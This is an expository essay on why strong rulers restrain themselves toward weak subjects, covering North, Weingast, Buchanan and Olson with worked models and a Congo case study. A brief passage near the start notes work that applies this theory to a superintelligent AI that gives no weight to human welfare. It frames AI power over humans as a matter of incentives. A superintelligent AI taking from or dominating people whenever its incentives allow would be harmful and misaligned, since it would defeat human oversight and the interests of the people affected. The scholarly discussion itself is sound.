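# Constraining strong agents: how political economy explains rulers who act in the interests of the weak

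## Why a ruler strong enough to protect is hard to restrain

Constraining strong agents is a problem in political economy, the study of how power and wealth affect each other. The problem is to explain why a ruler would ever take less than everything from his subjects, or do them some good, when nobody has the power to make him. A ruler here is any party strong enough to take what it wants from weaker ones by force, such as a king, a dictator, an elected government, or an armed group that holds a valley. The subjects are the weaker parties, whose persons and property the ruler could seize.

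Economists developed most of the modern answers to this problem to explain the history of human states, such as why some kings repaid their lenders and others robbed them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies the same theory to a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than the most capable people in nearly every domain.

In trade, lending and investment, one person usually hands something over now and collects later, so people want someone who can make the other side pay. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, an enforcer who can compel everyone to pay is in effect a government, and a government with that much force can also seize the property it protects or tax away all the income from it. It has reason to, because it needs money to reward its supporters and fight off its enemies, and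 its supporters will ask it to ruin their competitors. The political scientist Barry Weingast called this power to both protect and confiscate the fundamental political dilemma. *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast 1995) concludes that thriving markets need both a well-designed economic system and political foundations that limit the state's ability to confiscate wealth.

Predation here means taking from subjects by force or threat without giving equal value in return. Historians of the state do not treat it as an aberration. The economic historian Douglass North wrote in *Institutions, Transaction Costs, and the Rise of Merchant Empires* that, for most of history, the state behaved more like the Mafia than like an organisation concerned with economic growth. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly compared European states of the past few centuries to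 protection rackets that had the advantage of legitimacy.

### The ruler as a seller of protection

In 1981 North gave the dilemma a form that many later economists adopted. His ruler seeks as much revenue as he can get by selling protection and justice in return for taxes. Protection is cheaper to provide on a large scale, since one army can guard a thousand farms for less than a thousand farmers would spend guarding their own. Total income therefore rises when the ruler takes over the job, but this doesn't settle who keeps the increase.

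North (1990), in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, restated the model and compared the ruler to a discriminating monopolist, a sole seller who charges each group of customers as much as it will pay. A merchant who can sail to another port gets better terms than a peasant who has nowhere else to go. The division of the gains shifts if the ruler acquires better weapons or the peasant finds somewhere else to go.

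This arrangement does not lead the ruler to choose the rules that would make the country richest. In *The Historical Evolution of Polities*, North recalled two constraints from the 1981 model that usually push a ruler away from those rules. The first is competition. Rivals at home or abroad could replace the ruler, so he avoids offending powerful subjects even where the rule they object to would raise output. The second is the cost of collecting taxes. He has to measure what people earn and gather his share through officials with their own interests, so a poorer economy that is easy to tax may bring him more revenue than a richer one that is hard to tax.

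When the Mexican government sold its banks in the early 1990s, a sale the Hoover Institution article describes, it chose revenue over a sound market. It raised more money by selling them in a form that left few competitors, since investors will pay more for a bank that faces little competition. But the buyers spent most of their capital on the purchase and kept little in reserve, and when the peso fell four years later, the banking system collapsed. The bailout cost taxpayers about $100 billion, roughly a fifth of a year's national income.

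So North's ruler does protect people for a price, and they may well be better off than they would be without him, but nothing in the model ensures that he will stick to that price. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, asked what stops a state from using violence to extract the whole surplus. They granted that a ruler can often raise more revenue by striking a bargain that gives his subjects some security, but worried about whether he would keep it. Suppose a farmer will drain a marsh only if the ruler promises him a low tax. The ruler gains by making the promise, but once the field is dry he can gain by breaking it. A farmer who foresees this may not drain the marsh at all.

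### Why a contract does not solve the problem

When a landowner hires a manager, economists call the landowner the principal and the manager the agent. The agent acts on the principal's behalf but has interests of his own. The standard remedy is a contract that ties the agent's pay to results. The manager might keep a share of the harvest and owe a penalty if he sells the seed corn. On paper, many constitutions look roughly like such a contract, with the ruler as the agent and the subjects as the principal.

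The landowner's contract works because a court can enforce it, with the backing of someone who can send bailiffs. Nobody can enforce a penalty clause against the ruler. Anyone who could would be stronger than the ruler, and the subjects would then have the same problem restraining that enforcer.

In his 1990 book, North describes a perfect enforcer as a neutral party that could, without using any resources, tell whether someone had broken a contract and make the offender compensate the victim. Real enforcers must spend resources on both tasks, and they have their own interests. Yet North thought that large-scale trade between strangers requires coercive enforcement, and he summarised the dilemma: "If we cannot do without the state, we cannot do with it either." He added that if we assume everyone simply maximises wealth, it is hard to build even an abstract model of a state that enforces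 contracts impartially.

Most economists who write about contracts avoid this problem by taking the state's enforcement as given, as Aldashev and Zanarone (2014) observe in *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions*. Their model includes the ruler as a player. An employer promises a worker a wage, and the worker makes an effort only if he expects the employer to pay it and the ruler not to take it. The ruler can jail an employer who cheats. Since nobody can jail the ruler, he is restrained only by the prospect that the employer and worker will stop producing anything within his reach, and that he will lose the taxes he would have collected from them in later years.

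In the model, good courts do little for workers when the ruler can take most of what people earn, because a worker gains nothing from being paid a wage that the ruler then confiscates. Aldashev and Zanarone looked for this pattern among former colonies and found that better contract enforcement raised foreign investment and income per head only where the ruler's power to expropriate was sufficiently constrained. To rule out the explanation that richer countries can afford better institutions, they relied on variation in courts that traces back to a country's legal tradition and variation in constraints that traces back to population density in the 1500s. This method works only if those old differences affect present incomes solely through courts and constraints, which is a strong assumption to make about legal tradition. The finding fits the dilemma well but falls short of proving it.

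### Restraint, useful service and shared aims

Saying that a ruler "acts in the interests of the weak" can mean different things. It can mean that he shows restraint by taking less than he could. A ruler who could take the whole harvest but takes a third shows restraint, even if he despises the farmers and does nothing else for them. The phrase can also mean that he provides useful services, such as hunting down bandits or keeping the roads open, because safe farmers and busy roads bring in more tax. Or it can mean that he shares his subjects' aims and values their welfare for its own sake.

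Rulers who protect farmers for different reasons would act differently when circumstances change. Suppose a silver mine opens and the ruler no longer needs the farmers' taxes. A ruler who shared the farmers' aims would go on protecting them. One who had kept the roads open for the revenue would let them decay, and one who had held back only because seizure would spoil next year's harvest would no longer have a reason to do so.

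The theories of North and those who followed him deal almost entirely with restraint and useful service, partly because economists like to see how far self-interest alone will go. The Hoover Institution article also argues for this focus over looking for leaders with the right values. It grants that such leaders exist, but doubts that the countries of the developed West grew rich over several centuries because they had more of them. Thompson takes the extreme case of a strong party that gives no weight to the welfare of the weak, and finds conditions under which it still stops short of full predation. It is reassuring that this restraint doesn't depend on anyone's good character, but it lasts only as long as those conditions hold.

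### When holding back pays

If no outsider can enforce the ruler's promise, he will keep it only if he wants to. Economists call an arrangement self-enforcing when each party finds it worthwhile to keep without an outside enforcer. A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because its maker either cannot break it or would be worse off for breaking it. The loss usually comes later, because a ruler who robs people today will find less to tax tomorrow.

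How much that matters to him depends on his discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much he values a gain next period relative to the same gain now. With a discount factor of 0.95, a payment of 100 next year is worth 95 to him today. A patient ruler's discount factor is near 1.

Now let the ruler choose once a year. He can seize everything within reach, which brings him S. His subjects then hide their grain and plant only what they mean to eat, and in every later year he gets only a small amount, s. Alternatively he takes a moderate tax, T, and his subjects go on producing, so that he faces the same choice again next year. S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. Writing δ for the discount factor, the two courses are worth:

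- restraint: T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)
- seizure: S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

He does at least as well by restraint if T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, and rearranging gives the condition:

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose seizure brings the ruler S = 100 this year and s = 5 in every later year, while restraint brings him T = 30 every year. By seizing, he gains an extra 70 this year and loses 25 in every year after that. He holds back only if he cares enough about those later losses, which here requires a discount factor of at least 70/95, or about 0.74. With a discount factor of 0.95, restraint is worth 600 to him and seizure 195, so he holds back.

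That calculation assumes the ruler expects to stay in power. If he instead has a 30 percent chance of losing power each year, whatever he does, and gets nothing once he is out, he discounts next year's gain both because it comes later and because he may not be there to collect it. His effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, which is below the threshold, so he seizes.

| Yearly chance of losing power | Effective discount factor | Value of restraint | Value of seizure | What he does |
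|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 600 | 195 | holds back |
| 20% | 0.76 | 125 | 116 | holds back, just |
| 30% | 0.665 | 90 | 110 | seizes |

The switch happens at a risk of about 22 percent a year. The ruler's character and patience are the same in every row, and he could swear the same oath in each, but his subjects have reason to believe it only in the first two. By the same logic, North and Weingast expected early modern kings to break their promises when a war threatened their survival.

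Subjects might respond to an insecure ruler by paying him more. At an effective discount factor of 0.665, raising the tax from 30 to 37 would be enough to keep him from seizing. In his 1990 book, North makes the general point that the smaller the chance of another round, the larger the payoffs needed to sustain cooperation. Subjects therefore have to pay most for restraint when their protector is least secure. Even a ruler who refrains from seizing can leave them very little.

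The condition rests on assumptions that North thought the real world seldom meets. The same parties must keep dealing with each other indefinitely, and each must be able to see whether the other has kept the bargain. The bargain fails if everyone knows when the ruler's time in power will end. In his last year he has no future revenue to protect, so he seizes what his subjects produce. They foresee this and produce little that year, so he has no reason to hold back the year before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the bargain fails from the start.

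A ruler patient enough to pass the threshold can restrain himself, but whether he does depends on what he and his subjects expect of each other. If subjects expect the ruler to rob them, they produce little, and a ruler who expects them to produce little whatever he does may as well take what there is. Aldashev and Zanarone prove that in their model this mutual distrust can persist however patient the ruler is. North saw a historical counterpart in China, where emperors had many of the powers of an absolute ruler and enjoyed long stretches of peace, yet the rule of law never developed. He concluded that theories of this kind allow several outcomes, and that people's beliefs help determine which one occurs.

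Restraint becomes easier to sustain when S or s falls, when T rises, or when the ruler gives more weight to the future. Economists and political scientists have proposed a number of conditions that could bring this about:

- limits on government that people agree to in advance
- a lasting stake of the ruler's own in what his subjects produce, like that of the settled robber whom the economist Mancur Olson called a stationary bandit
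- subjects who can leave, or who can withhold what they have not yet produced
- subjects who can act together against a ruler who breaks the rules
- checks that the ruler accepts on himself
- institutions that make a broken promise expensive even in an emergency
- a threat of overthrow serious enough to make sharing power the cheaper course
- a ruler who continues to need his subjects' work

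## Limits on government agreed in advance

People who expect to live under a ruler might try to settle what he may do before he takes power. The American economist James Buchanan spent much of his career on this idea, first with Gordon Tullock and later with Geoffrey Brennan. He treated a constitution as a bargain in which each person gives up some freedom to harm others in exchange for everyone else doing the same. His assumptions about power grew more pessimistic over time. He began with people who do not yet know which of them will have the advantage, and he later assumed a government that raises as much revenue as the rules allow.

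### Choosing a voting rule

Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) starts with a group whose members already have property rights and must work out how to make decisions together. Each member faces two kinds of cost. External costs are those that other people's actions impose on him without his agreement, such as smoke from a neighbour's chimney or a tax he voted against. Decision costs are the time and effort he spends reaching agreement. He wants the rule that minimizes their sum.

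*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* examines how the number of people who must agree to a public decision affects the outcome. Suppose any resident of a town can order repairs to his own street at the taxpayers' expense. He gets most of the benefit and pays a small share of the cost, so residents order far too many repairs and everyone's taxes go up. If two residents have to agree, fewer bad decisions get through. If all of them have to agree, no bad decisions get through, because nobody consents to a decision that makes him worse off.

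Decision costs, by contrast, rise with the number of people who have to agree. When only a few have to agree, the others can replace anyone who holds out for a better deal. Under unanimity nobody can be replaced, so each person can demand the whole gain from the agreement in return for consenting.

Here are some invented figures for one farmer in a village of ten, which has to make decisions about shared ditches:

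| Farmers who must agree | External cost he expects | Decision cost he expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 3 | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 38 | 10 | 48 |
| 6 | 29 | 14 | 43 |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 8 | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| 9 | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| 10 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

This farmer would prefer a rule that requires seven of the ten to agree. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing in their analysis to single out a simple majority, which here is six. If leaving the ditches to private arrangements would cost him 55, he would accept village control under a rule of five, six, seven or eight, but not if three farmers could decide for everyone or if all ten had to agree.

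The best rule also depends on how much a bad decision could hurt. Suppose the village wants to decide who owns the fields, and the farmer expects external costs three times as high as for ditches, with the same decision costs. The total is now lowest when eight people must agree, but it is still 68. If leaving ownership alone costs him only 50 in quarrels and nuisance, he is better off giving the village no power over it. In the theory, this is why people limit government. They require near-unanimity for decisions about what they most fear losing, and withhold the power entirely where even that is too risky.

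Buchanan and Tullock point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship has the lowest decision costs of any rule. Its total costs look low only to someone who expects to be the dictator, because everyone else must also count the external costs.

The farmers still have to agree on the rule itself, and Buchanan and Tullock assume this agreement must be unanimous. Although they consider unanimity hard to reach, they expect people to agree on rules much more readily than on the decisions made under them. A farmer voting on one ditch knows whether it will water his field, but when he chooses a rule for the next thirty years, he can't tell which ditches will be proposed or how often he will be on the losing side. He expects to win some votes and lose others, so he looks for the rule that would suit someone in an average position, and his neighbour does the same. They may disagree about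 how a rule would work in practice, but discussion can often settle this.

To gain from a slanted rule, a person would have to foresee which issues will arise and how they would turn out under each rule. He would also need to be confident that his gains on those issues would outweigh his losses on all the others, and he would have to persuade everyone else to accept the rule.

A ruler already in power knows which side he will be on. Buchanan and Tullock conceded that, on economic grounds, members of a dominant group who hold power would never choose rules that give everyone else an equal part in government. They thought their analysis had "little relevance" to a society split into permanent groups with one clearly on top, though it could still apply despite considerable inequality as long as people could move between groups. This greatly limits the theory's use for the problem of restraining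 a strong ruler, because it explains the limits that rough equals would place on a government they have yet to create.

### A contract between unequals

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan dropped the assumption that people don't know where they will end up. He asked what self-interested people would agree to if some were stronger than others and everybody knew it.

The argument in *Constitutional Contract*, the chapter that sets out the theory, begins with two people on an island without law. Each can gather bananas, guard his own pile or raid the other's, and he shifts his effort between these until no further change would make him better off. Buchanan called the result the "natural distribution", a term he took from the economist Winston Bush. Fairness plays no part in it, so someone who is bad at gathering but good at stealing may do quite well.

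*Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* gives a numerical example of the next step, an agreement to disarm. In anarchy, the stronger person, A, ends up with 10 units and the weaker one, B, with 2, because both waste effort on guarding and raiding. If they agree to disarm, they can put that effort into production, and A gets 15 and B gets 7. Each gains 5 without having to admit that the other deserves what he has.

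Disarmament alone may not be enough to persuade B. If he lives better by stealing from A than he could by working, he will turn down a deal in which each keeps what he produces. A then has to add a payment in goods or land. Buchanan thus derives a kind of redistribution from pure self-interest. A pays because peace is worth more to him than the payment, but B receives it only because he can do damage.

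Someone who can't do much damage gets a much worse deal. The strong may be able to kill the weak but prefer to let them work and take what they produce. Buchanan wrote that the bargain may then be "something similar to the slave contract", in which the weak produce for the strong and keep a little more than they could have secured in anarchy. He admitted that this was a "somewhat tortuous" interpretation of slavery, but he included it because he wanted a theory that covered every case.

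Two people can police their own agreement, because each knows that if he cheats, the other will go back to fighting. In a community of a hundred, one theft barely affects what the other ninety-eight do, and they have little reason to chase the thief. Everyone is therefore tempted to cheat, so the members also agree to set up an enforcer, which Buchanan called the protective state. Like a referee, it decides whether someone has broken the rules and applies the agreed penalty, but has no authority to change the rules.

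He distinguished this from what he called the productive state, through which people jointly buy things that are hard to buy individually, such as national defence. Voting and compromise are appropriate here, because people want different amounts and have to share the cost. The full contract limits violence and defines who owns what. It also specifies what the enforcer may do, what the productive state may supply, and how the productive state may decide and tax.

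The terms of such a contract can change as the parties' relative strength changes. Suppose that years later A comes to believe a fight would now leave each of them with 6. By A's estimate, B's 7 is then hardly better than what B would get by fighting, so A may offer to move from 15 and 7 to 13 and 9 to keep the peace. Buchanan expected such offers to come mainly from people living on inherited property, because they could hardly defend it in a real struggle and so have more to fear than people who live by their own talents.

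The same reasoning can work against the weak. If A's advantage grew until he could expect 14 from a fight, the old contract would be worth only 1 to him, and he could press for more. So an agreement made in advance protects the weaker party only while he keeps roughly the bargaining power he had at the time.

### Why obeying the procedures is not enough

Buchanan thought a government could follow every agreed procedure and still take too much. In *The Threat of Leviathan*, he gives the example of three people who pay equal taxes and decide by majority vote. They consider three projects, each costing $99, or $33 per person. Each project brings $35 to two of them and nothing to the third, with a different person left out each time. If they vote on the projects one at a time, all three pass by two votes to one. Each person then has paid $99 and received $70, so all three would have been better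 off with no government spending.

Voting on the three projects as a package would solve the problem in this example, since everyone would reject it. But governments make real budgets piece by piece. Buchanan thought spending also grows because politicians win friends by starting programmes and officials get promoted when their agencies grow. He pointed out that American government spending rose fortyfold in real terms between 1900 and 1970, to about a third of national product, almost entirely through ordinary democratic procedures. That growth fits his account, but it could also have happened because the public grew richer and wanted more schools and pensions.

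### Limiting what a ruler can tax

In *The Power to Tax*, Brennan and Buchanan (1980) modelled government as a "revenue-maximizing Leviathan" and asked how much taxing power citizens would grant it, knowing that it would use all of it.

Suppose the ruler may tax only salt. The demand for salt is P = 20 − Q, where P is the price and Q the quantity people buy. Each unit costs 4 to produce, and competition keeps the price before tax at 4. Without a tax, people buy 16 units. A tax of t per unit raises the price to 4 + t, so people buy 16 − t units, and the ruler's revenue is:

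R = t(16 − t) = 16t − t²

As the tax t rises, revenue changes at the rate 16 − 2t, which reaches zero at t = 8. The ruler therefore sets a tax of 8. The price rises to 12, people buy 8 units, and he collects 64.

Economists measure buyers' gain from a market by their surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. Before the tax, the surplus was ½ × 16 × 16 = 128. After the tax, buyers keep ½ × 8 × 8 = 32 and the ruler collects 64. Nobody receives the remaining 32, which people would have gained from the 8 units they no longer buy.

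The form of a tax can restrain a ruler even when the law doesn't cap its rate. Under a salt tax, subjects keep something even if the ruler sets the rate that raises the most revenue, because they can buy less salt. If he could instead charge each subject exactly what salt was worth to that subject, like North's discriminating monopolist, he could take the whole 128.

Now add a second good, say candles, with the same cost and demand, and suppose the price of one doesn't affect demand for the other. Economists who assume that a government needs a fixed sum usually advise it to spread the tax widely, because small taxes on many goods put people off buying less than a large tax on one. If the government needs 64 and stops there, they are right. A ruler who takes all he can makes the wide base look much worse:

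| | Only salt taxable | Salt and candles taxable |
|---|---|---|
| Government that stops at 64: tax per unit | 8 | 2.34 |
| Government that stops at 64: surplus lost | 32 | 5.5 |
| Revenue-maximising ruler: revenue | 64 | 128 |
| Revenue-maximising ruler: surplus lost | 32 | 64 |

The narrow base works like insurance. It costs subjects an extra 26.5 if the government turns out to be modest, but saves them much more if it maximises revenue. Suppose the first 64 of revenue always pays for things subjects value and anything beyond that is wasted. With the wide base, a revenue-maximising ruler then costs them 128, 64 in wasted revenue and 64 in lost surplus. With the narrow base, they lose 32 under either kind of government. On these numbers, the narrow base is better if the chance of a revenue-maximiser is more than about one in five, so subjects may want it even if they expect most governments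 to be modest.

Brennan and Buchanan also reversed the usual advice to tax goods that people will keep buying at almost any price. Economists like such taxes because they waste little, but a ruler can raise them very high.

A narrow tax base limits how much the ruler collects but gives him no reason to spend it well. To give him one, Brennan and Buchanan proposed tying taxes to goods that people want more of when the government does its job. Suppose the ruler may tax only petrol, with the same demand and cost as salt. If he spends 20 on roads, drivers will be willing to pay 4 more for each unit of petrol, and demand becomes P = 24 − Q. His best tax is now 10, which raises 100. After paying for the roads he has 80, compared with 64 if he doesn't build them. Drivers' surplus also rises, from 32 to 50. If he could tax only salt, the same roads would leave him with 44 instead of 64, so he wouldn't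 build them.

The ruler still builds too little. The roads bring him an extra 36 in revenue, so he won't pay more than that for them. If they cost 40, he would leave them unbuilt, even though they would be worth 54 in total, 36 to him and 18 to drivers.

The petrol tax gives even a selfish ruler a reason to build roads, but the example doesn't explain why he taxes only petrol. He could raise another 64 by taxing salt as well. Brennan and Buchanan's ruler doesn't, because the constitution forbids it. They assume he is greedy but obeys the law, so he takes all it allows and no more. The limits must also cover other ways of raising money, and *The Power to Tax* has a chapter on governments that print it. Competition between jurisdictions, which they saw as a partial substitute for tax limits, depends less on the ruler's obedience.

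### Who agreed to the contract

Critics have objected that nobody ever agreed to Buchanan's contract. They argue that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so this one cannot give subjects a duty to obey their ruler or give the ruler a duty to respect the contract's limits.

Buchanan accepted that no state began this way, and that people who inherit a set of rules have a weaker moral reason to keep them than people who gave their word. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he proposed a different test, in which people compare what they have under the present rules with what they could expect if everyone renegotiated the rules today. Someone who already has about as much as he could expect from renegotiation has reason to leave the rules alone. As more people have less than they could expect, more break the law, and the community must either spend more on policing or change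 the rules.

This is a sensible account of why some constitutions last, but it has significant weaknesses. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, reports that Hartmut Kliemt, an editor of Buchanan's collected works, judged the theory to offer at best a "fictional consent". What a person could get by renegotiating also depends on how strong they are, so an arrangement that treats a powerless person badly may still pass Buchanan's test.

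Slavery is the hardest case for Buchanan's contract theory. The political theorist Carole Pateman argued that his contract gives formal standing to the rule of the strong over the weak. The philosopher David Gauthier pointed out that slaves would leave if somebody removed their chains and guards. Buchanan replied in 1988 that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with an alternative that is really available, and that a slave with a master close by has no independent life to go to. But the master is the reason the slave has none, and by Buchanan's reasoning a master who destroys his slave's other options thoroughly enough stops coercing him.

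Buchanan also wanted every reform to have the consent of everyone whose rights it would change. As Meadowcroft notes, this would seem to give slaveowners a veto over abolition unless someone buys them out, as the British government did in 1833. Meadowcroft would fix this by adding a right of exit, so that an arrangement counts as an agreement only if the weaker party may leave it. That rules out slavery and is consistent with Buchanan's respect for the individual, but slaves would still need someone strong enough to force their masters to let them leave.

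*An Economic Theory of the Evolution of Governance* (Benson, 1999) offers a rival history in which people who are better at violence than at production organise to extort wealth from producers. The state grows out of that organisation, not out of an agreement to hire an enforcer. They can demand anything from a modest tribute to slavery, depending on how much their victims would lose by fighting back. Benson cites anthropological evidence that people in early groups kept order mostly by cooperating, while conflict between groups was everywhere. Buchanan could accept much of this, since the terms of his contract also depend on the balance of force. But if states usually began this way, most subjects never had a chance to set limits in advance.

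### Who makes the enforcer obey

Even a contract that everyone had signed would run into the earlier problem that no court stands above the ruler. As an objection to Buchanan, it goes like this:

1. A large group can keep its agreement only with an enforcer stronger than any of its members.
2. The people who run the enforcer are as self-interested as everyone else.
3. Nobody has enough force to punish the enforcer.
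4. So the enforcer will break the agreement whenever it pays.

Buchanan conceded most of this. He wrote in *Constitutional Contract* that there was "no obvious and effective means" of constraining the enforcer, and credited Thomas Hobbes with seeing this in the seventeenth century. In his replies, Buchanan looks for a way around one or another of the premises.

In *The Paradox of “Being Governed”*, Buchanan imagined an enforcer with no interests of its own. Robinson Crusoe, who knows that he will want to stay in bed, builds an alarm clock and sets it the night before. People who make a social contract want something similar, ideally "a robot that could do nothing but follow automatized instructions" or, failing that, an impartial outsider. But an enforcer is harder to control than a clock. Subjects can't destroy an army that misbehaves the way Crusoe can smash a clock that rings at midnight.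 Somebody would also have to build the robot and keep control of its instructions. Buchanan complained that American federal judges, who were supposed to be referees, had started rewriting the rules.

He also considered letting the players dismiss the referee. People who can't leave the game may insist on some democratic control over judges and other enforcers, even if it makes the refereeing worse. This helps if the referee leaves when told to, but a ruler with an army can refuse.

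Brennan and Buchanan (1985) later examined the assumption that people are simply self-interested in *The Reason of Rules*. Good constitutional rules benefit everyone, including those who do nothing to defend them, so each person is tempted to leave their defense to others. Brennan and Buchanan hoped to overcome this with shared norms, a sort of "civic religion" that would lead people to value the rules for their own sake. Constitutions may well need such loyalty, but it goes beyond self-interest, and Buchanan had set out to show how far self-interest alone could go.

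The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay doubted that any constitution could hold back a determined majority. Econlib's *Can a Constitution Limit the State* summarises his argument that a coalition of half the voters plus one will get the constitution it wants, by reinterpreting the old one if it can't amend it. He argued that requiring a larger majority doesn't help, because the coalition can bribe enough people to change sides. The article cites American, French and British history in support. His argument is least convincing where the bribes would cost more than the coalition stands to gain, and a high voting threshold can raise that cost.

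Other theorists have questioned the claim that nobody can punish the enforcer. No single subject can, but many acting together might. In the earlier example of the ruler who chooses between seizure and restraint, a signed constitution does not change the 100 he can seize this year or the 30 he can collect every year by holding back. It can still affect his choice if it changes what his subjects do when he breaks it, for instance by setting a clear limit that they all know they should defend.

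## The ruler's own stake in what subjects produce

A ruler whom nobody can punish may still avoid harming his subjects if he lives off what they produce. Mancur Olson called such a stake an encompassing interest, meaning a share of total output large enough that harming producers noticeably harms the ruler. If a thief steals a farmer's ox and the next harvest fails, the thief loses almost nothing, but a king who collects a third of every harvest loses his share.

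### From roving to stationary bandits

Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) starts with a puzzle from China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country and taxed it heavily for their own profit. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continuously while bandits soon moved on.

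Suppose ten roving bands raid the same valley, and each is equally likely to be the next to raid it. A band that leaves the farmers their seed gives up loot today and has only one chance in ten of collecting from the next harvest, so it takes the seed too. The farmers learn to plant very little, which soon leaves little to steal. If one band drives out the other nine and stays, it can collect from every later harvest, so it gains more by leaving the farmers their seed. It takes only part of each crop, as a tax. It also stops anyone else from robbing or killing the farmers, because they are now its source of income.

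Olson thought that governments of large populations normally began like this. Like Buchanan, he believed that a small group can keep the peace by consent, but that in a large one each person gains too little from order to help keep it. He wrote that nobody had ever found a large society whose members had obtained order by agreement. His theory doesn't depend on such an agreement, since the bandit gains by settling down whether or not his subjects agree.

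### How much a secure ruler takes

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, worked out how far this self-interest goes. Suppose subjects would produce an output of Y if nobody taxed them. A tax at rate t discourages work, so they produce only a fraction r(t) of Y. In the simplest case r(t) = 1 − t, which means that a 30 percent tax cuts output by 30 percent. An autocrat who keeps all the revenue collects:

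R = t(1 − t)Y

As t rises, revenue changes at the rate (1 − 2t)Y, which reaches zero at t = 1/2. The autocrat therefore takes half of what his subjects produce, and they produce half of what they could. If Y is 100, they produce 50, he takes 25 and they keep 25. He stops at one half because a higher rate would bring in less revenue, which is also why Brennan and Buchanan's ruler stopped raising the salt tax.

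Now put a majority of voters in charge, and assume they are just as selfish. They tax everyone and share the revenue among themselves. But they also work for a living, and earn a share F of all the income in the market, on which they pay the tax like everyone else. Their total income is:

F(1 − t)(1 − t)Y + t(1 − t)Y = [F + (1 − F)t](1 − t)Y

This is highest where (1 − F)(1 − 2t) = F, and solving for t gives:

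t = (1 − 2F) / (2(1 − F))

With F = 0, the formula gives the autocrat's rate of one half. A majority that earns a quarter of all income (F = 1/4) chooses a rate of one third. Output is then 67, and the majority gets 33 of it. At the autocrat's rate it would get only 31, because the extra revenue would be less than its members' lost earnings. At F = 1/2 the best rate is zero, and a majority that earns half or more of all income gains nothing by taking from the rest. McGuire and Olson call such a majority's interest "super-encompassing".

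The argument supports giving power to people with a broad stake in what the country produces, but many people with power in a democracy have a narrow one. Olson pointed out that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity. Such a group has no reason to stop seeking favours until each dollar it gains costs the country about a hundred.

The size of the stake also determines what the ruler spends on public goods such as roads and policing. An autocrat who receives half of any extra income will build a road only if it raises his subjects' income by at least twice its cost. A road that costs 10 and adds 15 would benefit the country, but he would receive only 7.5, so he doesn't build it.

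To see both effects, suppose that potential output depends on public spending, G, according to Y = 40√G. The autocrat collects a quarter of potential output, so he maximises 10√G − G by spending 25. The majority with a quarter of all income gets a third of potential output before paying for public goods, so it maximises (40/3)√G − G by spending about 44. A majority with half of all income doesn't tax to enrich itself, only to pay for public goods such as roads.

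| | Autocrat | Majority earning a quarter | Majority earning half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Spending on public goods | 25 | 44 | 56 |
| Income produced | 100 | 178 | 225 |
| Revenue the rulers keep for themselves | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Income people keep after tax | 50 | 119 | 169 |

People keep more than three times as much in the last column as in the first, though nobody in any column cares about anyone else. Even the autocrat's subjects have 50, and they would have nothing if there were no public order (G = 0).

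### Armed groups and mines in eastern Congo

Olson supported his theory with historical examples, but it is easy to find examples for or against it. The eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo offered a better test, because the government lost control of large areas there in the 1990s and dozens of armed groups moved in. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) asked when such groups stop raiding and settle down.

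No government had kept records, so his team compiled its own. Surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, training local people who knew the village's history and interviewing households in private. They then compared the accounts to produce a yearly record, from 1995 to 2013, of who had controlled, taxed and guarded each village and its mines.

In 2000, firms that process coltan rushed to buy it ahead of the release of the PlayStation 2, which used it, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006. Coltan is hard to get past a roadblock unseen because a miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, whereas a gold miner produces only a few grams and often swallows them to hide them. If armed groups settle where they can tax, a coltan boom should draw them to the mines, and a gold boom to the villages where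 miners' families spend the money.

For each mineral, Sánchez de la Sierra compared places that had it with places that didn't as its world price rose and fell. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, when the price rises to about 2.7 times its former level (one unit on a logarithmic scale). Asterisks mark estimates that are clearly distinguishable from zero.

| Chance that an armed group… | Coltan price | Gold price |
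|---|---|---|
| controls the mine | +7* | +5 |
| provides security at the mine | +6* | +5 |
| controls the village | +4 | +12* |
| provides security in the village | +2 | +15* |

The coltan effect came mainly from places near an airstrip, where traders could fly the sacks out. When the coltan price rose, the groups were also more likely to close their courts and tax offices in villages near coltan mines, apparently because they could now earn more from a roadblock at the mine.

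These estimates rely on people's memories of events up to 20 years earlier, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But faulty memory is unlikely to produce one pattern for coltan and a different one for gold. The results support Olson's claim that robbers will provide protection when it is profitable. They also show that the transition can be violent. Armed groups first fought over the mines, and in 2000 the share of coltan areas attacked rose by 65 percentage points.

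### Rulers who expect to leave

McGuire and Olson assume that the autocrat is secure and that his subjects know it. Olson considered this too optimistic, because any autocrat may come to fear that he won't last, and no judge can hold him to his promises. A ruler then gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax he expects to collect from it. Suppose an ox is worth 50 and earns its owner 10 a year, of which the ruler takes half. If he expects to rule for four more years, he would collect 20 in tax by leaving the ox with its owner, but would gain 50 by seizing it. Even a ruler who doesn't discount the future must expect to last more than ten years to gain more from the tax. This example applies the earlier condition on patience and security to a single asset.

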